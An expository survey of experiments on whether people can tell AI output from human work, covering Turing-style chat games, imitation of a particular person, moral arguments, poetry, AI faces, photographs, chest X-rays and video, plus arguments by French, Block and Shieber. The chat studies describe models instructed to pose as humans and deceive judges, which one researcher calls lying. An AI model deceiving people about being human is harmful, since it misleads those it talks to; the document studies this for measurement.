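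Judges in the three-party test often based their verdicts on a partner's writing style or the flow of the conversation. They were most accurate when they relied on how a partner handled questions or on what the partner didn't know. One judge correctly chose the human because that person didn't know something "that any AI should know". To pass, a model therefore has to withhold much of its knowledge.

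### Longer games with GPT-5

Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 Prolific participants and games that always lasted 15 minutes, to answer the objection that five minutes is too short. The typical conversation had 22 messages, up from 8. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona.

Judges took GPT-5 for the human in 89 of 150 games (59%) and Llama in 84 of 151 (56%). The 90% interval for the judges' accuracy is 34% to 47% against GPT-5 and 38% to 51% against Llama. Both systems therefore meet a limit of "at most 55% correct", but neither meets a requirement of between 45% and 55% correct.

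It is hard to tell from these results whether the extra time helped judges. GPT-5's score is not comparable with GPT-4.5's, because the model and the duration both changed. Llama was tested both times, and Prolific participants judged it to be the human in 65% of the five-minute games and 56% of the longer ones, but that drop could be due to chance. The undergraduates, who had been the better judges, did not take part in the longer test.

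### Two-minute chats with 1.5 million players

The largest conversation test was an online game that the company AI21 Labs launched in 2023. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports results from the game's first month, when more than 1.5 million people played. Players chatted with one hidden partner for two minutes, usually exchanging four or five messages each, and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4, and had many personas. Some would leave the chat if a player was offensive.

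Players guessed correctly in 68% of games. They caught 60% of the bots, which Jannai and colleagues describe as not much better than chance, and recognised 73% of the people. The two rates give a d' of 0.87, enough to pick out the bot in about 73% of pairs of one bot and one person. The players therefore did better than the judges in the two-party test of GPT-4, who had a d' of 0.34 despite having more than twice as long. One possible reason is that the players could play as often as they liked and see how many of their guesses were right. Some also faced models other than GPT-4.

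The game also shows why a tactic needs testing on people as well as bots. The d' values in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| What the player did | Bots caught | People recognised | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 60% | 73% | 0.87 |
| Was very polite | 52% | 81% | 0.93 |
| Talked about social media trends | 55% | 80% | 0.97 |
| Asked for something an AI would usually refuse | 65% | 75% | 1.05 |
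| Used rude or vulgar language | 64% | 76% | 1.06 |

Players who talked about social media trends recognised more people than average but caught fewer bots, mainly because they answered "human" more often. Players who were rude or made forbidden requests were better at identifying both people and bots, but they chose these tactics themselves and may have been better judges anyway. Many players took rudeness as a sign that their partner was human, and caught only 52% of the bots that used vulgar language.

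Some people pretended to be bots by using phrases such as "As an AI language model", but their partners still recognised them as human 75% of the time. The players most often mistaken for bots reused replies they had received from real bots.

### Three-party tests that caught the AI

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's 1950 instructions as closely as they could and set no time limit. Their judges, from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, identified GPT-4 Turbo in 36 of 37 games. The other three-party test with a high detection rate, by Restrepo Echavarría, had only ten games, so its nine correct verdicts are consistent with a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

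Temtsin and colleagues also ran the game between a man and a woman, the comparison that Turing's criterion requires. Judges were wrong in 21 of those 37 games, but in only 1 of the 37 games with GPT-4 Turbo. The model failed by Turing's criterion, and it would also have failed with a pass mark of 50% or 70% correct identifications.

These results seem to contradict the 73% for GPT-4.5. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that other studies may have reported passes because of short time limits, since their own judges took about 14 minutes on average to identify the AI. But GPT-5 and Llama did well even in 15-minute games, so time is unlikely to be the main reason. The length of a game also didn't significantly affect accuracy in the Canterbury study, although judges there misidentified the AI only once, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

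The AI's instructions probably matter more. The Canterbury prompt instructed GPT-4 Turbo to pose as a student there and to use formal language with frequent grammatical errors and answers of at most two sentences, which is an odd way for a student to chat. The prompt also contained no information about life at the university, whereas Jones and Bergen told their models which psychology courses were running. It included an instruction to pause before answering, which a language model cannot do by itself. Unless the software added the pause, judges could have noticed how fast the replies came.

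The results conflict less if we compare only models that had no successful persona. In the three-party test at UC San Diego, undergraduates identified GPT-4o without a persona in 45 of 54 five-minute games (83%). That rate is much closer to the 97% at Canterbury than to the 31% the same undergraduates scored against GPT-4.5 with its persona.

The model also matters, since judges took GPT-4.5 for the human more often than they did GPT-4o when both had the same short prompt. Differences between the judges may explain part of the disagreement too. The Canterbury judges each played only one game, in a supervised room after a practice session, while Prolific participants worked from wherever they were. Testing GPT-4 Turbo with the slangy persona on the Canterbury judges would show how much the instructions contributed.

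Newer models have since overtaken every model in these conversation tests, so the failures are weak evidence about the best current systems. The passes still show what AI could do by 2025.

### Imitating a particular person

An AI has a harder time passing as a particular person to people who know that person. To test this, Wellyanto and colleagues designed the Personal Imitation Game. A judge chats with the real person and an impersonator, and has up to ten minutes to say which is which. The players discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid personal questions that would immediately identify the real person, such as what the judge gave them for a birthday.

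The researchers first measured how well people can imitate their friends. In ten groups of three friends, judges picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, so the impersonators succeeded 43% of the time.

A chatbot imitated the study's lead author. For each reply, it searched an archive of about 434,000 messages from the author's conversations and passed the most relevant excerpts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model also received a personality profile, notes on the author's writing style and a short autobiography. The 20 judges did not know an AI was involved.

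When the chatbot and a human friend both posed as the author, judges chose the chatbot in 7 of 10 rounds. When the chatbot competed with the author, they chose it in 7 of 20. Beating a friend shows that the chatbot imitates the author well, but only the rounds against the author test whether judges can tell it from the real person. The 95% intervals are wide, at 40% to 89% against friends and 18% to 57% against the author. The author also had to hold two chats at once.

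The chatbot most often went wrong by overdoing the author's habits. Judges noticed too many emojis and the same greeting three times. The chatbot also missed chances to use information it had. One judge recognised the author from a remark about a trip they had taken together, and the chatbot did not respond to that remark. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 judges said they had suspected it. Judges can therefore notice that a reply doesn't sound like their friend without suspecting that an AI wrote it.

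The result depends heavily on who judges. Wellyanto and colleagues cite another study, the Individual Turing Test, in which AI imitations of one person were far more convincing to strangers than to acquaintances. So a milestone about imitating a particular person should specify how well the judges know that person.

### Moral judgements

Studies of finished texts often ask judges which text they prefer or agree with, as well as which one is AI. An AI text can do well on one question and badly on the other. In Aharoni and colleagues (2024), *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, US adults read ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why an action was or was not wrong. They first compared the passages on qualities such as virtue, believing that people had written them all. They then learned that a computer had written one passage in each pair, and they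 tried to identify it.

According to PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, participants rated the AI passages as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy than the human ones, but correctly identified them as AI-written about 80% of the time. The AI passages therefore clearly failed to pass as human writing, even though participants preferred them.

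Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, also measured both. They had 30 people and two old OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family answer 60 questions, ranging from everyday choices to moral dilemmas, and justify their answers. New participants then read the answers one at a time and said whether each came from a human or an AI and whether they agreed with it. They earned a small bonus for each source they identified correctly.

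Participants were right 64% of the time when the AI answers came from the older model and 71% when they came from the newer one. The newer model was easier to spot partly because it was wordy and repetitive, often repeating the word "appropriate" from the question. If judges are unbiased, 71% accuracy on single answers corresponds to about 78% on pairs, so these participants detected AI answers about as well as those who scored 80% in the paired study.

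Next, Garcia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the older model's answers to make them shorter and add typos. Accuracy fell below 60% but stayed above chance. Participants still treated typos as a sign of a human writer, although the AI answers now contained about as many as the human ones.

Participants agreed more with the human answers to questions with no moral stakes. They agreed more with the AI answers to dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing a person off a footbridge to save five others, though this preference was significant only for the newer model. Overall, they agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, whether or not one had written them.

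Garcia and colleagues interpret this last result as a bias against AI. But participants could also have attributed answers to an AI because they disagreed with them. In that case, an AI could raise its fooling rate just by giving answers that judges agree with. A test can reduce this problem by pairing each AI answer with a human one that reaches the same conclusion.

### Poetry and fiction

Poetry readers also preferred the AI's work, but unlike the readers of moral arguments, they could not identify it. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, showed each of 1,634 participants five poems by a well-known poet and five that ChatGPT had written in that poet's style. Participants were right in 46.6% of 16,340 judgements, which is significantly below chance but within a five-point margin of it. The confidence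 interval would be wider if it allowed for the small number of poems, which came from only ten poets and ChatGPT's imitations of them.

In a second experiment, other readers rated the AI poems higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty, but rated poems lower when told that AI had generated them. Most of the judges in the detection experiment seldom read poetry, so the study does not show whether poets or critics could have told the difference. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied in an essay that ChatGPT's poetry is "incompetent and banal".

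Trained writers have judged AI fiction, but mainly for quality. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), graduate-level creative writers and AI models imitated 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers compared the passages without knowing their source. When the models worked from prompts alone, readers with training in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages for quality and closeness to the author's style, while other readers' preferences were mixed.

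When the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the trained readers instead preferred the AI passages on both counts. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the passages written from prompts but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. A detector that works on ordinary chatbot prose may therefore miss prose from a model fine-tuned on a single author.

These preferences do not show whether the trained readers could have identified the AI passages. To test a fiction milestone, organisers would need to show the same passages to editors or novelists and ask which an AI wrote. They would also need longer samples, because a reader has little chance of noticing in 450 words that a plot does not develop or that a character changes without reason.

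## Tests of images and video

Since 2022, judges' accuracy on AI-made faces has ranged from 43% to 85% across experiments, and the newest generators have not been the most convincing. A generator's release date can matter less than its training, the photographs its images are compared with and how researchers prepare the images.

### Faces made by GANs

The best-known result comes from *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022). The faces were made with a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, which trains one neural network to generate faces and another to distinguish them from photographs, until the second no longer can. The 315 paid judges saw one face at a time, drawn from 400 AI faces and 400 photographs of similar people, and were right 48.2% of the time. Another 219 judges, who learned about typical flaws in AI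 faces and got feedback on every face, were right 59.0% of the time.

*AI Hyperrealism* (Miller et al., 2023) reanalysed the first group's answers by race. The generator, StyleGAN2, was trained on a collection of faces that was about 69% White. Judges took 69.5% of the White AI faces to be human, but only 52.2% of the real White faces. For all other faces, the two rates were 50.5% and 51.3%. The overall accuracy of 48.2% therefore combines about 41% on White faces, which made up a quarter of the set, with about 50% on the rest. If a milestone requires judges to score between 45% and 55%, the AI passes on the whole set but fails on the White faces.

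Miller and colleagues then showed the White faces to 124 White Americans, who judged 65.9% of the AI faces and 51.1% of the real ones to be human. The AI and real faces differed in features such as proportions and memorability. Participants noticed these features but misinterpreted them, while a machine-learning model could use them to tell the faces apart with high accuracy.

StyleGAN2 also had an advantage that few generators will have in other tests, because the real faces came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, the collection of online photographs it was trained to imitate.

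### Faces from newer generators

Kramer and colleagues got a similar result with ChatGPT. For each of 96 photographs, they asked it for a picture of a new, fictional person with the same background, lighting, gender and ethnicity. ChatGPT's pictures were cleaner than many of the photographs, so the researchers adjusted their colour, brightness, contrast and blur to match. By the study's estimates, judges recognised 62% of the real faces but only 20% of the AI ones, which gives a d' of −0.54.

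Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found the opposite, although they also used ChatGPT and took their real faces from Flickr-Faces-HQ. They had ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 write a prompt to recreate each of 70 photographs and then generate a portrait from that prompt. The 1,664 volunteers judged 20 portraits each and were right 85.2% of the time. The reported figures imply a d' of 1.9 for ChatGPT's portraits and 2.3 for Imagen's.

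Several differences could explain this gap. Kim and Kim did not adjust colour or sharpness. Their participants most often said they had looked at texture or for a painting-like appearance, which Kramer and colleagues' adjustments may have disguised. Kim and Kim also gave participants four practice portraits with feedback. Their participants were volunteers who chose to play an online game, whereas Kramer and colleagues paid theirs. The generators may have differed too, because Kramer and colleagues describe ChatGPT as passing the request to the image model DALL·E, while Kim and Kim used ChatGPT-4o's own image generation. A milestone defined only as "ChatGPT portraits" could therefore be met or missed depending on the version and the editing.

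Two other studies found that people could detect AI-generated faces moderately well. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), 172 people aged 18 to 30 saw each face for 2.75 seconds and correctly identified 57% of faces made with Adobe Firefly and 74% of real ones. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) cropped every face to a grey oval without hair, and its 54 judges were still right about 65% of the time for both AI and real faces. All the faces were White, yet the judges showed no sign of finding the AI faces more human than the real ones. The real faces came from a research database and the AI ones from a commercial website, so differences between the two sources may explain some of the judges' success.

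AI images of a face might be less convincing to judges who know it. Kramer and colleagues tested this with 100 celebrities, and judges were right 52% of the time. Familiarity made judges more willing to accept any picture of the person as real. Judges who knew a celebrity's face very well correctly identified 79% of the real photographs and 29% of the AI images, compared with 59% and 34% for judges who did not know the face at all. Those who knew the face were still better at telling the two apart, with a d' of about 0.25 compared with −0.18. When two real photographs of the celebrity appeared beside the picture, overall accuracy rose to 58%. The AI would therefore meet a milestone that limits judges' accuracy to 55% only if the test left out the reference photographs.

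Accuracy also varied with the judges' age and device. In Kim and Kim's study, it fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age among people using phones and 0.2 points among those using computers. Over 40 years, that is a drop of 24 points on a phone and 9 on a computer. People chose their own devices, so the study doesn't show that switching to a computer would help an older judge that much.

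Organisers can't rely on confidence to identify good judges. More confident people did better in Kim and Kim's study, but in Miller and colleagues' experiment, the people who missed the most AI faces were the most confident about them. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) reports that most people believe they can spot AI faces, although many rely on outdated visual cues.

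### Microsoft's photograph quiz

An image generator can make more mistakes in a whole scene than in a portrait. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analysed about 287,000 answers from Microsoft's online "Real or Not" quiz in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* More than 12,500 people played the quiz in one week of August 2024. Players saw one picture at a time, and 62% of their answers were right, which Roca and colleagues call only slightly better than flipping a coin.

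However, about two-thirds of the pictures were AI-generated, so a player who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. The players still had some skill. They caught 63% of the AI pictures and mistook about 41% of the real ones for AI, which gives a d' of about 0.6. With that skill, they would correctly pick the AI picture from a pair of one AI and one real picture about 65% of the time.

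Players did best with pictures of people and worst with landscapes. *What you see is not what you get anymore*, which tested landscapes, buildings and interiors, found a similar overall accuracy of 63.7%. The three pictures that quiz players misjudged most often were all real. Only 12.6% of players thought a photograph of US troops in Afghanistan was real. A fast shutter had made the rotor blades of a helicopter in the picture look still.

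GAN faces were one of only two kinds of AI picture that fooled players more than half the time, although GANs were the oldest technology in the quiz. Roca and colleagues point out that those GANs were trained on ordinary snapshots, so their pictures look like snapshots. Most of the other generators were *diffusion models*, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. Developers often tune these to make attractive, studio-quality images, which people have learned to recognise as AI-generated. This could also explain why StyleGAN2's faces fooled judges more than the portraits in Kim and Kim's study did.

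The other kind was *inpainting*, in which AI replaces one object in a real photograph. Most of the picture is still real, so a milestone for photographs needs to specify whether the AI must create the whole image.

Microsoft also reports that a detector it was still developing was right more than 95% of the time on both real and AI pictures. Because Microsoft tested its own product, the result needs confirmation from someone else, on pictures Microsoft did not choose.

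### Scene type, viewing time and hand-picking

A second large online experiment measured how the choice of images and the viewing conditions affect accuracy. In the first half of 2024, Kamali and colleagues showed 149 real photographs and 450 images from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion to more than 37,000 people (*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, 2025). Participants correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs. These figures exclude 72 pictures, 68 of them AI-made, that more than 90% of people had judged correctly, so the full set was easier.

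Portraits were the hardest type of scene to judge, because a single person in a simple pose against a blurred background offers few clues. The table shows how often participants were right and the d' calculated from those rates.

| Scene | AI images | Real photographs | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 72.7% | 71.1% | 1.16 |
| One person, full body | 77.2% | 75.5% | 1.44 |
| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% | 1.44 |
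| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% | 1.29 |

The differences would probably be larger without the exclusions. Kamali and colleagues found it especially difficult to generate full-body and group scenes without obvious flaws, so the pictures they left out probably included many such scenes.

The website also randomly limited how long people could view each picture. After one second, they were right 72% of the time on both AI images and real photographs. After 20 seconds, they identified 82% of the AI images, while accuracy on real photographs had levelled off at about 77%. Over that range d' rose from about 1.2 to about 1.65, so the first second provided most of the information.

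Extra time helped most with objects that could not work, such as a tennis racket with slack strings. Participants mentioned such errors in only 21% of their comments and anatomy in 61%, although the researchers found impossible objects in 59% of the difficult images and anatomical errors in 51%. A tennis player might spot the racket at once, so the best judge of a picture may be an expert in its subject. Training can also direct attention. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that US intelligence analysts got better at telling real images from AI ones after an expert spent 30 minutes pointing out patterns in examples.

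Kamali and colleagues chose their 450 AI images from more than 3,000. To measure the effect of that selection, they generated at least 11 new images from the same prompt for each of 39 chosen images and showed people all of them. The chosen image was harder to detect than the average new one in 35 of the 39 cases, but harder than the most convincing new one in only 18. A person who makes about a dozen attempts and picks well can therefore expect to match the researchers' choice.

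The benefit of hand-picking varied widely. Where people had detected the original, hand-picked image only 30–50% of the time, they detected the new ones 31 percentage points more often on average. Where they had detected the original more than 80% of the time, the difference was 4 points. The 31-point figure overstates the usual benefit of hand-picking because that group includes only the hand-picked images that fooled people most often. Hand-picking reduced detection by an average of 8 points for Midjourney, 17 for Stable Diffusion and 19 for Firefly.

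The choice of images can shape a study's headline finding. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 participants were right 54% of the time, but the study deliberately used difficult cases, with carefully selected Midjourney images. The result supports the claim that people struggle to identify the most convincing Midjourney images, which is narrower than the title.

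### Medical images

Radiologists are experts at reading scans, but their work rarely requires them to judge whether a scan is genuine. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four radiologists with 4 to 20 years of experience on chest X-rays from two recent general-purpose models, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. For some X-rays, each model received only the patient's age and sex and the findings from a real report. For others, it also received a healthy person's X-ray to alter.

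The X-rays were much harder to detect when the model started from a healthy X-ray instead of text alone. The radiologists caught 49% of the X-rays that gpt-image-2 made from text alone and 30% of those it based on a healthy X-ray. For Gemini, the figures were 64% and 38%.

Even for the hardest images, where their hit rate was 30%, the radiologists wrongly called only 7.6% of the real X-rays synthetic. This gives a d' of 0.91, which corresponds to about 74% accuracy in paired choice. The hit rates were low largely because the radiologists strongly tended to answer "real". They called 38% of the X-rays synthetic when 80% were, and nobody had told them the proportion. Three of the four sets would pass if the pass mark were a fooling rate of 50%, but none would come near a 55% limit on accuracy in paired choice.

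Wang and colleagues then showed each radiologist the altered X-rays they had missed again, this time beside the same patient's real X-ray. The radiologists now caught more of them. Part of the improvement may come from the paired format, which removed the tendency to accept every image as real.

*The Other Side of the Stethoscope* describes a 2025 study by Tordjman and colleagues in which 17 radiologists from 12 hospitals identified 41% of synthetic chest X-rays without any prompting and 75% after learning that some were synthetic. The two figures may not be comparable, because 7 of 17 is also 41%, so the first figure could be the share of radiologists who noticed anything unusual.

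Even if both figures are hit rates, the increase need not mean that the radiologists became better at telling the images apart. Suppose that throughout, their d' was 1.31, the value for all the images in the study by Wang and colleagues. A warning that only made them more suspicious could raise the hit rate from 41% to 75%, but it would also raise the false-alarm rate from 6% to 26%, which in a hospital would mean doubting about a quarter of genuine scans.

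### Video

The video experiments in earlier sections used deepfakes, in which the face is fake but the background, the camera movement and usually the body are genuine. Current video generators can create the whole scene, so errors can appear in more places, but a judge who knows how to inspect a face may miss errors elsewhere. Results for deepfakes are therefore weak evidence of whether judges can detect video from these generators.

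Deepfakes vary in how hard they are to detect. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review, describes an experiment in which viewers were most accurate on real videos, less accurate on easy deepfakes and least accurate on difficult ones. Kim and Kim cite work by Köbis and colleagues in which neither greater awareness nor a financial incentive helped people detect deepfakes. A bonus for correct answers may therefore do little to improve the accuracy of judges who don't know what to look for.

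A video milestone, like one for speech, needs to specify the length of the clips. Suppose a generator makes one visible mistake every 30 seconds on average, at random moments, and judges always notice a mistake and guess when they see none. They would pick out the AI video in 58% of pairs with five-second clips and 93% with one-minute clips. A test with short clips could therefore come close to a 55% limit even if the generator could not produce a convincing one-minute clip.

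The milestone should also specify whether the clips have sound, because a silent test can't reveal speech that doesn't match the lips or footsteps that come too late. A developer that tests its own video generator controls the prompts and the selection of clips, so it should report how many clips it generated for each one it showed. Alternatively, an independent organiser could write the prompts and use the first result for each.

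### Comparing generators, years and media

The table gives d' for the studies in this section that report both rates or enough information to calculate them, plus the deepfake experiment by Josephs and colleagues. All values are calculated from group averages, which usually makes them slightly closer to zero than the average of each judge's own d'. For example, the deepfake value is 1.20 instead of the published 1.29.

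| Study | AI items | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid | StyleGAN2, White faces | 30.5% | 47.8% | −0.45 |
| | StyleGAN2, other faces | 49.5% | 48.7% | 0.02 |
| Miller and colleagues | StyleGAN2, White faces | 34.1% | 48.9% | −0.38 |
| Kramer and colleagues | ChatGPT, invented faces | 20% | 38% | −0.54 |
| | ChatGPT, celebrities | 32% | 30% | 0.06 |
| | The same, with reference photographs | 56% | 38% | 0.46 |
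| Sulimani and colleagues | Generated Photos, cropped faces | 64.9% | 35.3% | 0.76 |
| Ivory and colleagues | Adobe Firefly, faces | 57.3% | 26.4% | 0.82 |
| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT-4o, portraits | 80.5% | 14.3% | 1.93 |
| | Imagen 3, portraits | 89.0% | 14.3% | 2.29 |
| Roca and colleagues | Several generators, mixed scenes | 63% | about 41% | about 0.6 |
| Kamali and colleagues | Three generators, scenes with people | 76% | 26% | 1.35 |
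| Wang and colleagues | gpt-image-2, X-rays from text | 48.7% | 7.6% | 1.40 |
| | gpt-image-2, altered X-rays | 30.2% | 7.6% | 0.91 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro, X-rays from text | 63.5% | 7.6% | 1.78 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro, altered X-rays | 37.8% | 7.6% | 1.12 |
| Josephs and colleagues | Deepfake videos | 73% | 28% | 1.20 |

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Diel and colleagues pooled results from 56 papers on how well people detect deepfakes, a term they apply to AI-made media in general. Kim and Kim cite it as part of the evidence that detection accuracy is often modest and sometimes close to chance.

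This kind of average describes the typical published experiment, but it can hide large differences between generators. In the table's six studies of unfamiliar faces, average accuracy is about 58%, but individual studies range from 43% to 85%. A pooled score near 50% could come from combining generators that fool everyone with generators that fool nobody, so it would not show that any of them is indistinguishable. A meta-analysis from 2024 also can't include the systems of 2026.

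Pooling studies is more informative about differences measured within each study. If many experiments compare trained and untrained judges on the same images, the generator's quality affects both groups, so the average difference between them shows whether training tends to help.

Comparisons between media have the same weakness as comparisons between years. If most image studies tested GANs from 2020 and most voice studies tested clones from 2025, the pooled averages would reflect the age of the systems as well as the medium. Ivory and colleagues avoided differences between judges by testing the same people on both media. Participants had a d' of 0.85 for Firefly faces and 0.20 for ElevenLabs voice clones, but the voices would probably have been easier to detect than faces from StyleGAN2.

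The same study looked for a general talent for detecting AI. People who did well with faces did only slightly better with voices, and the link was not statistically significant. However, each person judged just 40 voices, so luck could account for most of the variation in voice scores. The study therefore can't rule out a moderate shared skill, but it gives organisers no reason to assume that a judge who detects AI images well will also detect AI voices well.

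## What passing an indistinguishability test shows

It takes evidence beyond the test to show that an AI's output is as good as human work, that the AI can replace the people who do that work, that it can deceive, or that it is intelligent, although people may take a pass as evidence for any of these claims.

### Quality, replacement and deception

Judges who can't tell AI output from human work haven't noticed a consistent difference in quality, but some differences are hard to notice. For example, a listener won't know that an audiobook's narrator skipped a sentence without comparing the recording with the text.

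An AI can also pass with judges who notice every error. Suppose 10% of AI translations contain a serious error, compared with 2% of human ones. Judges who rely on these errors and otherwise guess would pick out the AI in 54% of pairs. The AI would therefore pass a test that allows judges to be right up to 55% of the time, while making serious errors five times as often as people. To support a claim about quality, evaluators need to count errors or get ratings from people who can check the work.

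Failing an indistinguishability test doesn't show that the AI's output is worse. In the study by Aharoni and colleagues, participants rated the AI's moral arguments above the human ones but still identified them as the AI's about 80% of the time.

Besides producing recordings, a voice actor takes direction, asks how to pronounce a name and points out a line that makes no sense. A test that uses finished clips measures none of this. If an editor has to choose the best of ten AI recordings, some of the actor's work has moved to the editor. Evidence that AI can replace the actor would come from a trial in which it does the whole job, including revisions, and the employer compares the cost and the amount of human help. AI could replace the actor without passing the test, though, because a client may accept a recognisably artificial voice if it is cheap enough.

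The test comes closest to measuring deception, since an AI that passes has led judges to a false belief. Jones told UC San Diego that the Turing test is "a game about lying for the models" and that they seem to be very good at it. The models in that study had instructions to convince the judge that they were human, so their success shows that they can deceive when told to. Finding out whether they would do so unprompted requires a different test.

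### Why imitation and capability come apart

An AI that is faster or better informed than people is easy to spot unless it hides these advantages. Turing expected an interrogator to try arithmetic, and suggested that the machine would make deliberate mistakes. In the GPT-4.5 study, judges were often right when they based their verdict on what a partner didn't know. Bergen says the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than intelligence. A score near chance therefore doesn't mean an AI's abilities are close to human level. They could be far higher in some areas and lower in others that the judges never tested.

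Zhang and colleagues report "minimal correlation" between how well AI systems imitate people and how well they score on conventional measures. They compare the two directly only for image captions, using BLEU and CIDEr, which score a caption by how closely it matches captions that people wrote for the same image. The GIT model had a higher captioning score than BLIP, but BLIP imitated people better.

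This is weak evidence for a general rule. With only eight models listed in the comparison, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be significant. BLEU and CIDEr scores also rise with similarity to human wording, so they aren't pure measures of ability. The two kinds of score agreed better in the object-naming task, where the system Detectron did very well on the standard measure and also had the highest fooling rate, at 49%, compared with 35% for the next best.

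Shieber's introduction to the 2004 collection lists further reasons why passing the Turing test is a poor research goal. One is that a machine can only pass or fail, so a failure gives developers no guidance. Reporting d' partly solves this, because developers can see whether a new version is harder to detect, but they would still need the judges' reasons to know what to fix.

### French's subcognitive questions

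In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French accepts that a machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but argues that the test is far too hard to be useful. He imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Its philosophers decide that a machine certainly flies if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets and bats all fail this test. French thinks the Turing test likewise detects only human intelligence, and that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass it.

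The argument relies on *subcognitive* questions, which reveal unconscious associations. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread". An interrogator could also ask candidates to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as a name for a teddy bear, or dry leaves as hiding places. Before the test, the interrogator asks other people 50 to 100 such questions. According to French, the candidate whose answers are closer to those people's average is almost certainly the human. Banning these questions wouldn't help, because ordinary questions about jokes, poems or analogies draw on the same associations.

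Turney (2001), *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, disputed this with a simple program that answered such questions by counting how often words appeared together on 350 million web pages. A rebuttal, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reports that the program failed even on simple questions because it ignored context and the relations between words. Modern language models use context extensively, so the rebuttal doesn't settle the matter for them.

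French predicted that a machine without human experiences, such as falling off a bicycle or tasting a strawberry, would fail the Turing test. GPT-4.5 has had neither experience, yet judges chose it over real people. This contradicts the prediction for ordinary judges, but doesn't test it for judges who can compare answers against survey results, because none of these judges had any.

The word-association task in the study by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to French's questions. People and AI systems, including the early OpenAI model GPT-3, each gave one word in response to a cue. Judges labelled 41% of GPT-3's associations and 42% of people's as AI-made, so they couldn't tell them apart. But software caught 91% of the AI associations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?* That figure may overstate software's ability, because some of the classifiers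 used features from the models that had produced the words. Even so, it suggests that French was right that human and AI associations differ, but wrong about how easily people would notice. An interrogator with 100 answers from each candidate would have a better chance than these judges, who saw one answer at a time.

French's scoring rule also has a flaw, because it favors the candidate whose answers are closer to the average. Suppose a typical person's rating differs from the average by about 2 points on each question, while a model trained on a great deal of human writing differs by only 1. The interrogator would then name the model as the human. A better rule would be to choose the candidate whose answers vary from the average as much as a real person's do. The model could then add random variation to its answers, and the interrogator could catch it only by knowing its particular errors.

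The seagull comparison holds up better than the prediction. An AI that fails an indistinguishability test may still be intelligent, just as a helicopter can fly even though it is easy to tell apart from a seagull.

### Block's lookup table and Shieber's reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) argues that passing the test doesn't guarantee intelligence. He defends *psychologism*, which he defines as the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. Block imagines a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything an interrogator could say during an hour's conversation. The replies are those that a fictional Aunt Bertha would have given. The machine would pass any test of up to an hour, but it only looks up answers.

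Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, agrees that such a machine is logically possible but argues that a test can rule it out in practice. In an *interactive proof*, an idea from computer science, a verifier asks unpredictable questions, and each correct answer makes it less likely that the other side is bluffing. A bluffer with a 50% chance of surviving each round has about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 20 rounds.

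Shieber first shows how a sample of conversations can reveal a general ability. Suppose an AI responds sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations. If judges try k conversations chosen at random, the probability that it responds sensibly in at least 75% of them is below

e^(−k/16)

The formula gives an upper limit of about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The exact probability for 100 conversations is lower, at most about 1 in 3.5 million.

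English carries about one bit of information per character, so a table of all possible conversations roughly doubles in size with each extra character. On a generous estimate, the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table of that size would cover conversations of only about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to speak. A machine that can handle longer conversations on any subject can't be relying on a complete table.

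The same calculation can be applied to Llama 3.1, whose 405 billion parameters take up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. A complete table of that size could cover only about 43 characters of conversation, or nine words, so Llama isn't Block's machine.

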